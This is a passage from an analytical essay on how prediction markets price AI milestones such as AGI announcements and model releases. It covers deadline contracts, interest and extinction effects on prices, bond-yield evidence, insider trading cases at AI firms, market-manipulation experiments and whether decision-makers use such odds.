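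A checkable rule can also push the date later. The mean year shown on Manifold was 2031 in April 2025, 2038 around March 2026, and 2046 about two months after that. Traders treat the last possible answer as "2049 or later", so no answer can count as more than 2049 in the mean. A mean of 2046 is three years below that limit, and any answer of 2029 or earlier is at least 20 years below it, so the market can give those early answers a combined chance of at most 3/20, or 15%. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about a similar test, and its 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% in October 2025.

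The market's forecast moved 15 years later in 13 months, surely by more than AI's prospects of passing the test worsened. Comments on Manifold's page suggest a better explanation for the shift. One user could find no plans for an actual test, and another thought no company would ever train a model to lie as well as the test requires. Traders who agree may be forecasting how Manifold will resolve the question, with little regard for how capable AI becomes. Other Manifold traders disagreed with this market. The Information found them evenly split on whether AGI would come before or after 2036.

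### Reading a series of deadlines as one forecast

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call a series of deadline contracts a deadline ladder and read all its prices together as one forecast of the date. They split the forecast into two parts, where "at all" means by the last deadline in the series:

P(by date d) = P(at all) × P(by date d, if at all)

A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket's contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and its contract on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders therefore thought a strike that year was likely, but if one happened that year, they gave it only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of happening by the end of February. Someone who saw only the 20-cent contract would have concluded that traders did not expect a strike.

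Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI can be split in the same way. In April, traders gave a 44% chance of an announcement by the end of 2029. Subtracting successive prices gives a 15% chance for 2026, 11% for 2027, and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together, leaving 56% for later or never. If OpenAI makes the announcement by the end of 2029, the chance that it comes in 2027 is 0.11/0.44, or 25%.

To find out which part of such forecasts carries information, Fan and colleagues score them with logarithms. If an event happens in a period to which traders gave probability P, the score is log₂ P, and a score closer to zero is better. Logarithms turn the product above into a sum, so the score splits exactly. If OpenAI made its announcement in 2027, the April prices would score:

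log₂ 0.11 = log₂ 0.44 + log₂ 0.25 = −1.18 − 2.00 = −3.18

The first term scores traders on predicting whether the event happens, and the second on predicting when. Fan and colleagues calculated both for 282 Polymarket series about geopolitical conflicts, using 12,573 daily readings. They compared the first term with a base rate from other conflicts, and the second with a forecast that spread the market's own total probability over the period at a constant daily chance. Prices added 0.25 bits of information per reading about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. About an eighth of the information concerned the date, and the estimate for that part is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.

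Nearly all the information about dates came from days when traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance. When they gave it less than a 20% chance, the dates implied by their prices were less accurate than those from assuming a constant daily chance. In January, for example, the contract on a strike on Iran by the end of that month reached 78 cents but paid nothing. A day before the actual strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents.

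The same comparison is possible for AGI. If the daily chance of OpenAI announcing AGI were constant, and the total chance by the end of 2029 were 44%, the chance would be about 10% by the end of 2026 and 23% by the end of 2027. The actual prices were only a few points higher, at 15% and 26%. Traders may have had a reason to expect an early announcement, but low-priced contracts are often overpriced, which could explain the difference just as well. The prices give some information about whether OpenAI will claim AGI this decade, but very little about which year to prepare for.

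Prices in the any-company series imply that, if no company has made the claim yet, the chance that one will is about 33% a year until the end of 2028, 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. Some decline makes sense, because silence until 2029 might suggest that companies were avoiding the word. It is harder to believe that a fall to 7% reflects what traders believe about AI.

It is uncertain how far results about wars apply to AI companies. Fan and colleagues also examined 208 geopolitical events that happened and had no published date. Among those whose main contract was trading a day before the first news report, 56% had a price of 50 cents or more. All 51 central-bank decisions in their sample, which had fixed dates, had prices that high a day ahead. Among the events without a published date, the median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but 32 cents for military strikes.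 An AGI announcement has no published date either. Many people would have to prepare for it, as they do for talks, but a company might keep it as secret as an army keeps a planned strike.

Using the whole series of contracts makes warnings about the next week more reliable, but it misses more events. Fan and colleagues counted any probability of at least 50% as a warning. When they used the single contract with the nearest suitable deadline, they caught 43.5% of the events, and 24.1% of the warnings were right. When they calculated the seven-day probability from the whole series, they got fewer warnings and caught 18.8% of the events, but 44.5% of the warnings were right. A laboratory's rival might prefer the single contract despite its false alarms, while a newspaper should probably prefer the series.

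### The cost of waiting

Fan and colleagues note that a price equals a probability only if traders are neutral about risk and the time value of money does not matter. The time value of money hardly matters over a week, but over ten years it can affect the price more than the evidence about AI does.

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years, everyone agrees that Yes has a 50% chance, and safe savings earn 4% a year. A dollar saved today would grow to $1.48 by then, so an expected payout of 50 cents is worth 50/1.48, or about 34 cents, today. Buyers of either Yes or No will pay no more than that. A No price of 34 cents corresponds to a Yes price of 66 cents, so any Yes price between 34 and 66 cents can persist. At 60 cents, for example, everyone knows Yes is overpriced, but nobody can profit by correcting the price, because No costs 40 cents and is worth only 34.

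In general, with probability P, interest rate r and T years to wait, the price can lie anywhere between:

P / (1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − P) / (1 + r)^T

The gap in this example is about 32 cents whatever the probability, but it is not centered on that probability. If the true chance is 5%, the range runs from about 3 cents to 36 cents. Traders who wanted to bring a 30-cent price down to 5 would have to lock up 70 cents per contract for a decade. Because of this waiting cost, unlikely and distant events can be overpriced by much more than they can be underpriced, which is a particular problem for any contract on a far-off catastrophe.

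Two traders can still bet if they disagree enough. The Yes buyer and the No buyer must put up a dollar between them now, and each must expect to earn at least as much as they would from interest. With 4% interest over ten years, their probabilities must differ by at least 48 percentage points. Traders at 75% and 25% would just about make the bet. Traders at 60% and 40% would both do better with a savings account, so their opinions would not affect the price.

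The wait on Kalshi's any-company series is shorter, but still long enough for the effect to matter. If stakes earned nothing and savings earned 4% a year, a price of 73 cents in June 2026 for a contract ending at the start of 2031 would be consistent with traders agreeing on any probability from about 68% to 87%. For the 64-cent contract that ends two years earlier, the range would be 60% to 71%. The nine-point rise in price between them could therefore correspond to a rise in probability of anything up to 27 points, and the odd 7% for 2030 may result from the interest traders forgo while they wait.

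Traders can sell a contract before it pays out. If someone expects the price to rise within a year, the rise has to cover only that year's interest, about two cents on a 50-cent contract. When a Manifold user worried about losing everything if AGI came after 2050, another replied that they could sell their shares in 2026. That plan is reasonable if other traders have changed their minds by then.

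Paying interest on stakes narrows the range. If the exchange paid 3% a year on money in open positions and traders let the interest compound, each side would pay up to 44 cents for the ten-year contract, and the Yes price could not stay outside 44 to 56 cents for long. At 4%, the range would close completely. The exchange has to pay interest on money already committed to a bet, because interest on idle cash gives traders another reason not to bet. The rate also has to keep up with savings rates for the whole decade, and traders have to trust the exchange to survive that long, when Kalshi has existed for only about half that time.

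Manifold traders give up no interest when they stake mana, the site's play money, on a question that resolves in 2040, but they cannot use that mana on a question that resolves next week. Metaculus users don't have this problem because they stake nothing. They still wait years for a score, which gives them little reason to keep a forecast up to date.

### When the winnings have no use

*AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a page by the research project AI Impacts, points out that a market cannot reward people for predicting an outcome that prevents the payout. Many people think human-level AI could lead to human extinction. If they are right, people who bet correctly on AGI might not live to collect their winnings.

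Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance and thinks money would be worthless in a third of those cases. She sees a 20% chance of AGI with useful money, a 10% chance of AGI with worthless money and a 70% chance of no AGI. She ignores the 10% case when she trades, because neither her winnings nor her stake would be any use to her there. In the other cases, AGI has a 20 in 90 chance, so a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives is worth about 22 cents to her. She would sell it at 25 cents, even though she thinks the chance of AGI is 30%.

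The effect is not limited to catastrophe. Let v be the value to a trader of an extra dollar if the contract pays, compared with an extra dollar if it doesn't. For a trader with probability P, the break-even price is:

P × v / (P × v + 1 − P)

In the example, v is two-thirds because the dollar is as useful as ever in two cases out of three and useless in the other. If AGI instead made everyone rich, an extra dollar would matter little to them, and v might be a quarter. The trader who gives AGI a 30% chance would then pay less than 10 cents for the contract. The prospect of either extinction or abundance therefore pushes the contract's price below the probability of AGI.

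A third possibility would raise the price. If a translator expects AGI to take her job, an extra dollar would be worth more to her in that world, so the contract would work as insurance. If that dollar were worth twice as much to her (v = 2), she would pay up to 46 cents for a contract that she gives a 30% chance. Readers cannot simply correct for v, because the price does not show how many traders fear for their jobs, expect to be rich or expect to be dead.

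For extinction, v is zero, so the break-even price is also zero, whatever the probability. Someone who gave AI a 20% chance of killing everyone by 2040 would still sell that contract for a cent, because she would keep the cent in every case where she was alive to spend it. A low price on human extinction would therefore not be evidence that the risk is low. After a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power for a week, the traders and the exchange could still settle the contract.

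This problem probably affects Kalshi's AGI contracts less than the arithmetic implies. They pay out on an announcement, so winners would have time to collect and spend the money unless the world changed within days. The problem grows as a contract's definition gets closer to what people care about. A contract that required AI to have transformed the economy would be far more informative than one about a press release, but it would pay out just when the value of money was most in doubt.

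### Contracts that settle sooner

One solution is to bet on milestones that come before AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on such milestones. They say planners should reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research. A contract on either development could pay out within a few years, while money was still useful.

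Both milestones have practical difficulties. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the test meant to settle a three-year contract could saturate before the contract ends. They also say that the laboratories are best placed to measure how much AI research they have automated. A contract on that would depend on the companies' own figures, which some of their staff would know early. Even if a milestone is priced well, readers still have to judge how much it tells them about AGI.

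A more radical repair does without the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that ends at random and pays people according to how well they anticipated its final forecast. Participants give their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every forecast there is some chance that the market closes. It then compares nearly everyone's forecast, p, with the final one, f, using this score:

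f × ln p + (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)

The score is highest when a participant's forecast, p, equals the final forecast, f. If the final forecast is 60%, someone who said 60% scores −0.67 and someone who said 30% scores −0.87. This rewards honesty because the last person has seen more evidence. Suppose I think the chance of AGI by 2040 is 30%, and I expect later participants to interpret evidence as I do. New evidence may raise or lower their forecasts, but if I could predict which, I should already have changed mine. My best guess of the final forecast is therefore 30%, so I expect to score highest by reporting 30%.

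Such a market could pay out next month on a question about 2040, or on human extinction, which would remove both the waiting cost and the payout problem. But the argument assumes that everyone would give the same probability before seeing their separate evidence. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that without this assumption the market is not truthful, meaning that participants can gain by misreporting their beliefs. The assumption suits AGI poorly. A sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance but expects the next participants to be enthusiasts who say 60% earns the most by saying 60%, and a market full of such sceptics would look unanimous.

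*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions whether these are markets in the usual sense, since people trade with a mechanism that pays them for predicting each other. It also describes the nearest thing to a trial, a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers settled the bets at the final prices. The paper notes that this is no evidence for the method, because the traders thought they were betting on the replications. In a proper test, researchers would tell participants from the start that only later forecasts would settle the bets, and would use questions whose answers they could check afterwards.

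### What interest rates add

Bond traders also have to think about the distant future, and their markets are far larger than any on Kalshi. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) summarises an argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, because they would already be rich or would not be alive to spend the money, so lenders demand a higher return.

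A simple textbook version makes the real rate the sum of three parts:

real rate = impatience + annual chance of doom + a × growth of consumption

Here *a* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no chance of extinction, growth at 2% and *a* equal to 1, the interest rate is 3%. A 2% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 5%, and so would growth of 4%. The possibility that money will become worthless drops out of the price of an AGI contract, but it raises the interest rate. A high rate could reflect either expected growth or fear of extinction, and government borrowing or a central bank's plans can also move it.

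Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that those with higher growth expectations had higher long-term real interest rates. This supports using rates as a rough gauge of expected growth, but it does not show what traders think about AI. Rates could be low because traders expect AI to have modest effects or because they have not thought much about AGI.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured US bond yields around the releases of leading language models and found that long-term yields fell. Nearly all the models were closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own computers. By Björkegren's account, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. In a model like the one above, a drop of that size implies that traders lowered their estimate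 of the annual chance of doom or abundance by 3 points in total, or cut their forecast of consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 points. Over the same period, forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of which were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points from 15 trading days before a typical closed release to 15 days after. They rose by about the same amount around a typical open-weight release, and the effect was close to zero when both kinds were pooled. The difference between open and closed releases was among the more reliable findings, but in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

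The yields are difficult to read as traders' opinions about AGI. Metaculus forecasts of the AGI date shifted similarly around both kinds of release, yet yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful link between the change in yields and how good a model was, or whether forecasters had moved their AGI dates earlier. Traders may care about who will profit from AI, or about how much firms will borrow to run open models themselves. Part of the movement was in expected inflation, since inflation-protected bonds moved less. The windows are also long enough to contain plenty of other news, so the results measure the effect of AI only if companies choose release dates unrelated to anything else moving the bond market.

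Even a clear result from bonds would be hard to compare with Kalshi's odds, because a bond trader can agree that some company will probably claim AGI before 2031 and still expect the economy to grow by 2% a year. The two markets could disagree only if the Kalshi contract required an AI that changed how much people consume or whether they survive. Kalshi's traders would then have to consider how much their winnings would be worth after such a change.

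## Insiders and manipulators in AI markets

The staff who prepare an AI model for release know roughly when it will come out, and a few of them choose the date. When they bet on that release, they trade against people who can only guess. Nobody yet has such knowledge of when AGI will arrive. Some AI contracts also draw so little money that anyone who wants to shift the odds can do so cheaply. Whether the cause is insider trading or manipulation, outsiders see the price move without any public news.

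Election markets are less exposed to insiders than AI markets, because millions of voters decide the result and no campaign worker can be sure of it. An AI company decides when to launch a model, what to call it and whether to open it to the public, and the contracts on Claude 5 and Claude Mythos depended on those choices.

### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said company policy forbids such use. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders do not know whether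 the bets concerned an AI model or how much money they made.

Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, raised the wider suspicions. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow an account, or wallet, without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales examined trades on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

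The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. Thirteen wallets that had never traded before bet $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

The browser bets look much more suspicious than the Altman bet, since anyone following that public dispute might have guessed he would return. But even the browser cluster proves little about OpenAI's staff. One person could own all 13 wallets and could have found a clue in public code, as the Harvard student Rishab Jain does with Google's apps. A search that starts from winning bets will always find some that look too good, so it would help to know how often new wallets make large bets on AI launches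 and lose. OpenAI has not said whether any of the 60 wallets belonged to the employee it dismissed.

### The charges against a Google engineer

The best-known criminal case at an AI company concerns bets on search rankings, not AI models. In May 2026, US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over bets on which people would top Google's list of the most popular searches of 2025. Prosecutors allege that he looked up the rankings with an internal tool weeks before Google published them, bet millions of dollars on Polymarket and made more than $1.2 million, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. They charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, sued him.

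Google put him on leave and said that the tool was open to all its employees. If the allegations are true, far more people than the team that compiled the list could have made the same bets. A release date may be just as hard to keep secret if engineers, marketing staff and outside partners all have to prepare for it.

On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. He says he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). That defence matters because commodities law covers certain financial contracts, known as swaps, and might not cover a bet that falls outside that definition.

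Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) describes the most relevant ruling, made on 26 October in a different case in Manhattan federal court. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, of using classified information to bet on the US operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty. The judge refused to dismiss the charges. She left the question of whether his contracts were swaps for trial, but ruled that commodities law covers people who trade on information they have misappropriated.

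The ruling does not decide Spagnuolo's motion, and two of the five counts against Van Dyke rest on provisions written for government information. The ruling's reasoning on misappropriation is broader. If other courts agree with it, it could apply to an AI company's employee who bets on a confidential launch date, provided the contract counts as a swap.

### How much trading is informed

Court cases reveal only the insiders who were caught. Researchers have therefore searched Polymarket's public records for accounts that win too often. The largest search, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines what that search can show.

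The method keeps each account's events, bet sizes and timing, but randomly chooses whether the account bought or sold. It repeats this 10,000 times, and an account counts as skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the random versions. For an account that makes ten equal bets at 50 cents, random choices would win nine or more about 1% of the time and eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so the account would need at least nine wins to count as skilled.

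By this test, 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners, and their trades caused most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The percentage alone is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% of accounts could pass by luck. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual-fund managers.

The traders in this small group are not necessarily insiders. As Nechepurenko points out, the test cannot distinguish skill at pricing basketball bets from trading on secrets. It also requires a record of at least ten events, so it excludes a person who opens a wallet, makes one bet on a launch and leaves. Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for such people separately, using signs like a new account that traded on one event and then stopped. They flagged 1,950 accounts, but nobody has measured how many belonged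 to insiders.

Insiders seem to prefer deadline contracts, which are common in AI markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve them. That makes sense, since insiders often know when something will happen. But the figure is fragile because the paper's inventory has only 32 markets from eight episodes, and 18 of the 32 concern US action against Venezuela or Iran. Only a comparison with ordinary trading could show whether insiders favour these contracts more than other traders do.

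The same paper tries to measure how much of a secret reaches the price before the news does:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a release contract opens at 20 cents, rises to 80 cents before the company announces anything and then pays a dollar, the score is 0.75, because 60 cents of the 80-cent rise came before the announcement. Anyone watching the price could have seen early that a release was likely. A high score does not prove insider trading, because good research by outsiders would produce the same score.

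The measure was hard to use. Nechepurenko could calculate a score for only 88 of 12,708 markets on military, regulatory and corporate events, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. The typical score was negative, meaning prices had moved away from the right answer before the event. Part of this is normal, because a deadline contract loses value every day that nothing happens. But the results give observers little reason to assume that someone who knows the answer has already corrected the odds.

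### Whether insiders help spectators

Scott Alexander holds that insider trading hurts traders, who lose money when they bet against insiders, but helps people who only read the odds, because it moves prices closer to the truth. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once promoted this as an advantage, telling Axios that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket now says that it prohibits insider trading and refers illegal trades to the authorities. Kalshi banned two people for insider trading in the same week that the OpenAI dismissal became public.

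Alexander's argument is strongest when the insider bets early and heavily. Insiders may do neither, because they make more money by buying before the price rises and so have reason to buy quietly. In the Google case, prosecutors say that Spagnuolo bet hundreds of dollars on the singer D4vd, who came first, when the market gave him only a slim chance. Spectators would have learned very little from a bet of that size. The bets from new wallets in the browser case were far larger, but they were placed within two days of the announcement. Readers who noticed them learned about a web browser slightly sooner, which would have helped few of them make a decision.

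There is also a cost to the odds themselves, because other people may stop trading. Suppose a trader posts offers to buy and sell a release contract that she thinks has a 40% chance of paying. Ordinary customers are equally likely to buy or sell, but 10% of her customers are insiders who always choose the winning side. A buy order is then a sign that the release is coming, and she has to allow for it:

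P(release, if someone buys) = (0.40 × 0.55) / (0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45

The 0.55 is the chance that a customer buys if the release is coming, with 0.45 from ordinary customers and 0.10 from insiders. She has to charge 45 cents to break even, and by the same reasoning she can pay a seller at most 35 cents. If 30% of her customers are insiders, she has to charge 55 cents and can pay at most 26 cents.

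Suppose an outsider finds a change in public code and concludes the chance is 50%. He would buy at 45 cents but not at 55, so in the second market his clue never affects the price. In the last days before a launch, the insiders' knowledge may more than make up for this. Months earlier, when even the company has not settled on a date, the market depends on outsiders like him. Insider trading could therefore make the odds more accurate just before a release but less accurate months earlier, when a business would want them for planning.

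Employers have their own objection to insider trading, because a market price can leak a launch date and a rival could use it to bring forward its own announcement. Alexander's distinction between traders and readers leaves out the company that owns the secret. Outsiders may not mind much if a market reveals an OpenAI launch date early, but they might if it revealed an unpatched security flaw.

The most serious worry is that insiders could change the event to win their bets. An employee who had bet against a release by 30 June would gain if testing delayed it past that date, and one who had bet on it would gain if testing finished early. Sometimes the choice of a model's name could decide whether a contract paid, as under the original rules for "Claude 5".

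Most executives who set release dates probably have too much at stake in their company to risk it for what these contracts pay. A junior employee who controls one step of a launch might be more tempted. The AGI contracts are more open to manipulation, because a company's own statement can settle them. The founders of a failing start-up could buy Yes on whether any company will claim AGI by the end of the year, and then claim it. Exchanges can ban such trades and cancel the winnings, but only if they find out who owns the account.

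### A field experiment in pushing prices

A manipulator buys to change the odds that other people see, and accepts that he may lose the money. He does not need to know or control anything about the event. In theory, other traders limit the damage. If he pushes a contract worth 40 cents up to 60, they can expect to profit by selling to him, and their selling should bring the price back down.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold questions, many of them about AI, to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought enough Yes shares to raise the odds by five percentage points in one group, bought enough No shares to lower them by five in another, and left the third alone. Each question had at least ten traders and could be moved that far for 200 mana or less, which was then worth $2 as a charitable donation. Because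 they chose the direction at random, any later gap in odds between the first two groups must come from their bets or from chance.

| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders partly reversed the effect, mostly in the first week, but more than half of it remained after 60 days. That remaining gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly three to eight points.

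Prices recovered faster in busy markets. In the week after the bets, traders reversed about half of the price change on questions with above-median trading in the previous 24 hours, and about a fifth on the others. They reversed 33% on questions with many traders and 17% on those with few. Prices on questions that also appeared on Metaculus recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, perhaps because traders could check another forecast. That difference is less certain because only 9% of the questions were on both sites. Prices didn't recover fully within the week in any of the groups.

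To explain the pattern, Rasooly and Rozzi simulate a small market in which 11 traders with equal wealth hold beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After someone pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents, it falls back only to about 53, even though nobody has changed their mind. Each trader has limited money and dislikes risk, so together they do not sell enough to cancel the push. The price recovers even less if traders learn from it:

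new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief

λ is the weight traders give the market price, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they believe it completely. At 1, nothing brings a manipulated price back. Vitalik Buterin had this danger in mind when he warned readers never to trust the betting charts completely. The possibility of insider trading makes manipulation easier, because traders give the price more weight when they assume that sudden buying in an AI market comes from someone at the company. A manipulator can imitate such buying with a few new wallets.

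Manifold's play money was a reason to doubt the results, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved part of the way back, but for the whole week they were recorded, they stayed higher in the markets the researchers had raised than in those they had lowered. The researchers had decided in advance to stop after a week because longer-lasting effects would be hard to detect in so small a sample.

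Both experiments used very small markets, averaging 27 traders in the first and 14 in the second, so the percentages do not carry over to a Kalshi contract with millions of dollars in it. The remaining error was also modest. It was half of the 5.6-point gap, or 2.8 points, so a reader would see about 43% instead of 40%. The result matters more for thinly traded AI contracts, such as those on Arena scores or on OpenAI announcing AGI. A manipulator there could also buy again each time the price fell, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi made a single bet on each question.

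Manipulation had much less effect in an earlier experiment at racetracks. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes of the bets. Races happen over and over, so bettors probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be. The Manifold experiment is a better guide to AI markets, because traders pricing a new kind of AI model have fewer similar cases to compare it with.

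*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of an election market in which a wealthy trader with a biased opinion could temporarily shift the price. The shift was larger when the trader held more of the market's money, and it lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. The simulated traders kept receiving new, mostly accurate information about the election. Traders betting on an AI release may go weeks without reliable news, so a distortion could last longer than the simulation suggests.

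However, it is hard to tell whether a large bet reflects knowledge or only the trader's wealth and bias. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump winning the US presidential election, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. Many observers suspected manipulation, but Trump won and the trader was paid. If a single trader bet heavily on one company in a market on who has the best AI, a reader could not tell from the odds alone whether the trader was informed, mistaken or trying to advertise the company.

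### Whether readers are fooled

A distorted price does harm only if people believe it, and the field experiment did not test whether they do. Two laboratory studies tested this and reached opposite results. In *Can manipulators mislead prediction market observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) gave traders private clues about an asset's value and asked observers, who saw only the prices, to forecast that value. In some sessions, some of the traders also had a reason to influence the observers' forecasts. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

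Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort the forecast could make prices uninformative and mislead the people who relied on them. If a manipulator also wants to profit from trading, honest traders can trade against him until moving the price becomes too expensive and he stops. A manipulator who cares only about the forecast will accept those losses.

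The two studies are therefore compatible, and the useful question about a real market is which kind of manipulator it attracts. Laboratory experiments cannot settle this. As Rasooly and Rozzi note, the traders are usually students with simple clues, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can rarely run more than a handful of markets. Laboratory observers also lack the news, trading volumes and rival forecasts that a careful reader could check, though television viewers who see only a percentage are closer to their position.

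### Who would want to move AI odds

RAND's report on AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues raises the concern that people with financial stakes in AI companies have reasons to move the odds on AI. An investor might want a company to look like the favourite before it raises money or lists its shares. A company might want an early date for AGI to attract staff and capital, while a rival or a short seller might want a later one. Losing a few thousand dollars on a thinly traded contract would be cheap publicity for someone with a stake worth hundreds of millions if a broadcaster then reported the odds. Such a person would resemble the well-funded, single-minded manipulator in the second laboratory study.

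The OpenAI and Google cases concern people who allegedly used secrets for profit. Neither involves an attempt to change what the public believed, so they are not evidence that anyone has acted on a motive to manipulate AI markets. The real-world attempts at manipulation that Rasooly and Rozzi cite were all in election markets, including US markets in the early 20th century and a market on the 1999 Berlin state election. Researchers could seldom tell whether those attempts had worked, because they could not know what the price would otherwise have been.

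The closest AI example is the jump in the price of the Grok contract after Elon Musk praised his chatbot. The Journal attributes the jump to his posts and does not report that he or his company traded. A well-known executive can move the odds without spending money by making a boast that traders believe, and no exchange has a rule against that. Buying contracts through anonymous wallets would cost money and leave a public record, so it may be a worse way for a company with an audience to move the odds.

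## Whether market odds can guide decisions about AI

Market odds can guide a decision only if the choice depends on how likely the event is. The probability at which the choice changes is the decision threshold.

Suppose a software firm was using Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. Switching to another model would cost the firm $30,000. If it waited and Fable 5 was still offline after 1 July, it would lose $90,000 of business. Waiting costs $90,000 × P on average, where P is the chance of the longer absence, so the firm should switch if:

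P > 30,000 / 90,000 ≈ 33%

At one point Polymarket's traders gave a 71% chance of a return by 1 July, which left a 29% chance of a longer absence, so the firm should wait. If its customers would leave after 26 June instead, the firm should switch, because the chance of a return by then was 58%, which left a 42% chance of a longer absence.

Using the market odds saves this firm only $3,900 on average compared with guessing 50%. With that guess it would have switched and spent $30,000, while waiting at 29% costs an average of $26,100. When the odds are close to the threshold, a small error in them can lead to the wrong choice, but the average loss is also small. If the true chance was 34%, for example, waiting would cost the firm an average of $600 more than switching.

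Thresholds may also explain why accurate odds have had so little effect. In January 2026, traders gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month, and Scott Alexander wondered in Astral Codex Ten whether any State Department official would plan differently at 40%. An official whose threshold for changing plans was 10% or 60% would act the same way at 20% as at 40%.

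The software firm only has to adapt to an event that it can't influence. A government considering an AI safety law has a harder problem, because it wants to know how the law would change the risk of an accident. It can't learn that from the ordinary odds of an accident, however accurate they are.

### Who acts on the odds

People often quote market odds, but there is very little evidence that institutions act on them. Dan Schwarz writes in Asterisk that some of the small internal markets at Google, Microsoft and intelligence agencies did better than others. Google's 2005 market used many entertaining questions to attract staff, as did the one Schwarz later built there. He does not mention a decision that any of these markets changed. Robin Hanson's favourite corporate example is Hewlett Packard. He notes in *Futarchy* that betting markets consistently beat the company's official forecasts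 of its printer sales. Hewlett Packard could therefore have planned production better by using the markets, but the example doesn't show that it did.

Ford came closer in the mid-2000s, when it set up markets to help choose which car features to put through expensive customer research. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a January 2026 essay that draws on a study by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, reports that Ford backed out halfway through because paying out the bets would have told traders which features it had tested and how customers had liked them. Ford turned the exercise into a contest in guessing what other traders thought. An AI company that used a market to choose between unreleased models would risk revealing its plans in the same way.

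Metaculus's ordinary forecasts have had little effect on institutions. It has also tried questions of the form "if policy X happens, what will Y be?", which are closer to what a policymaker needs. According to Schwarz, the people who use forecasts have not adopted these either, and forecasters face serious technical barriers in answering them.

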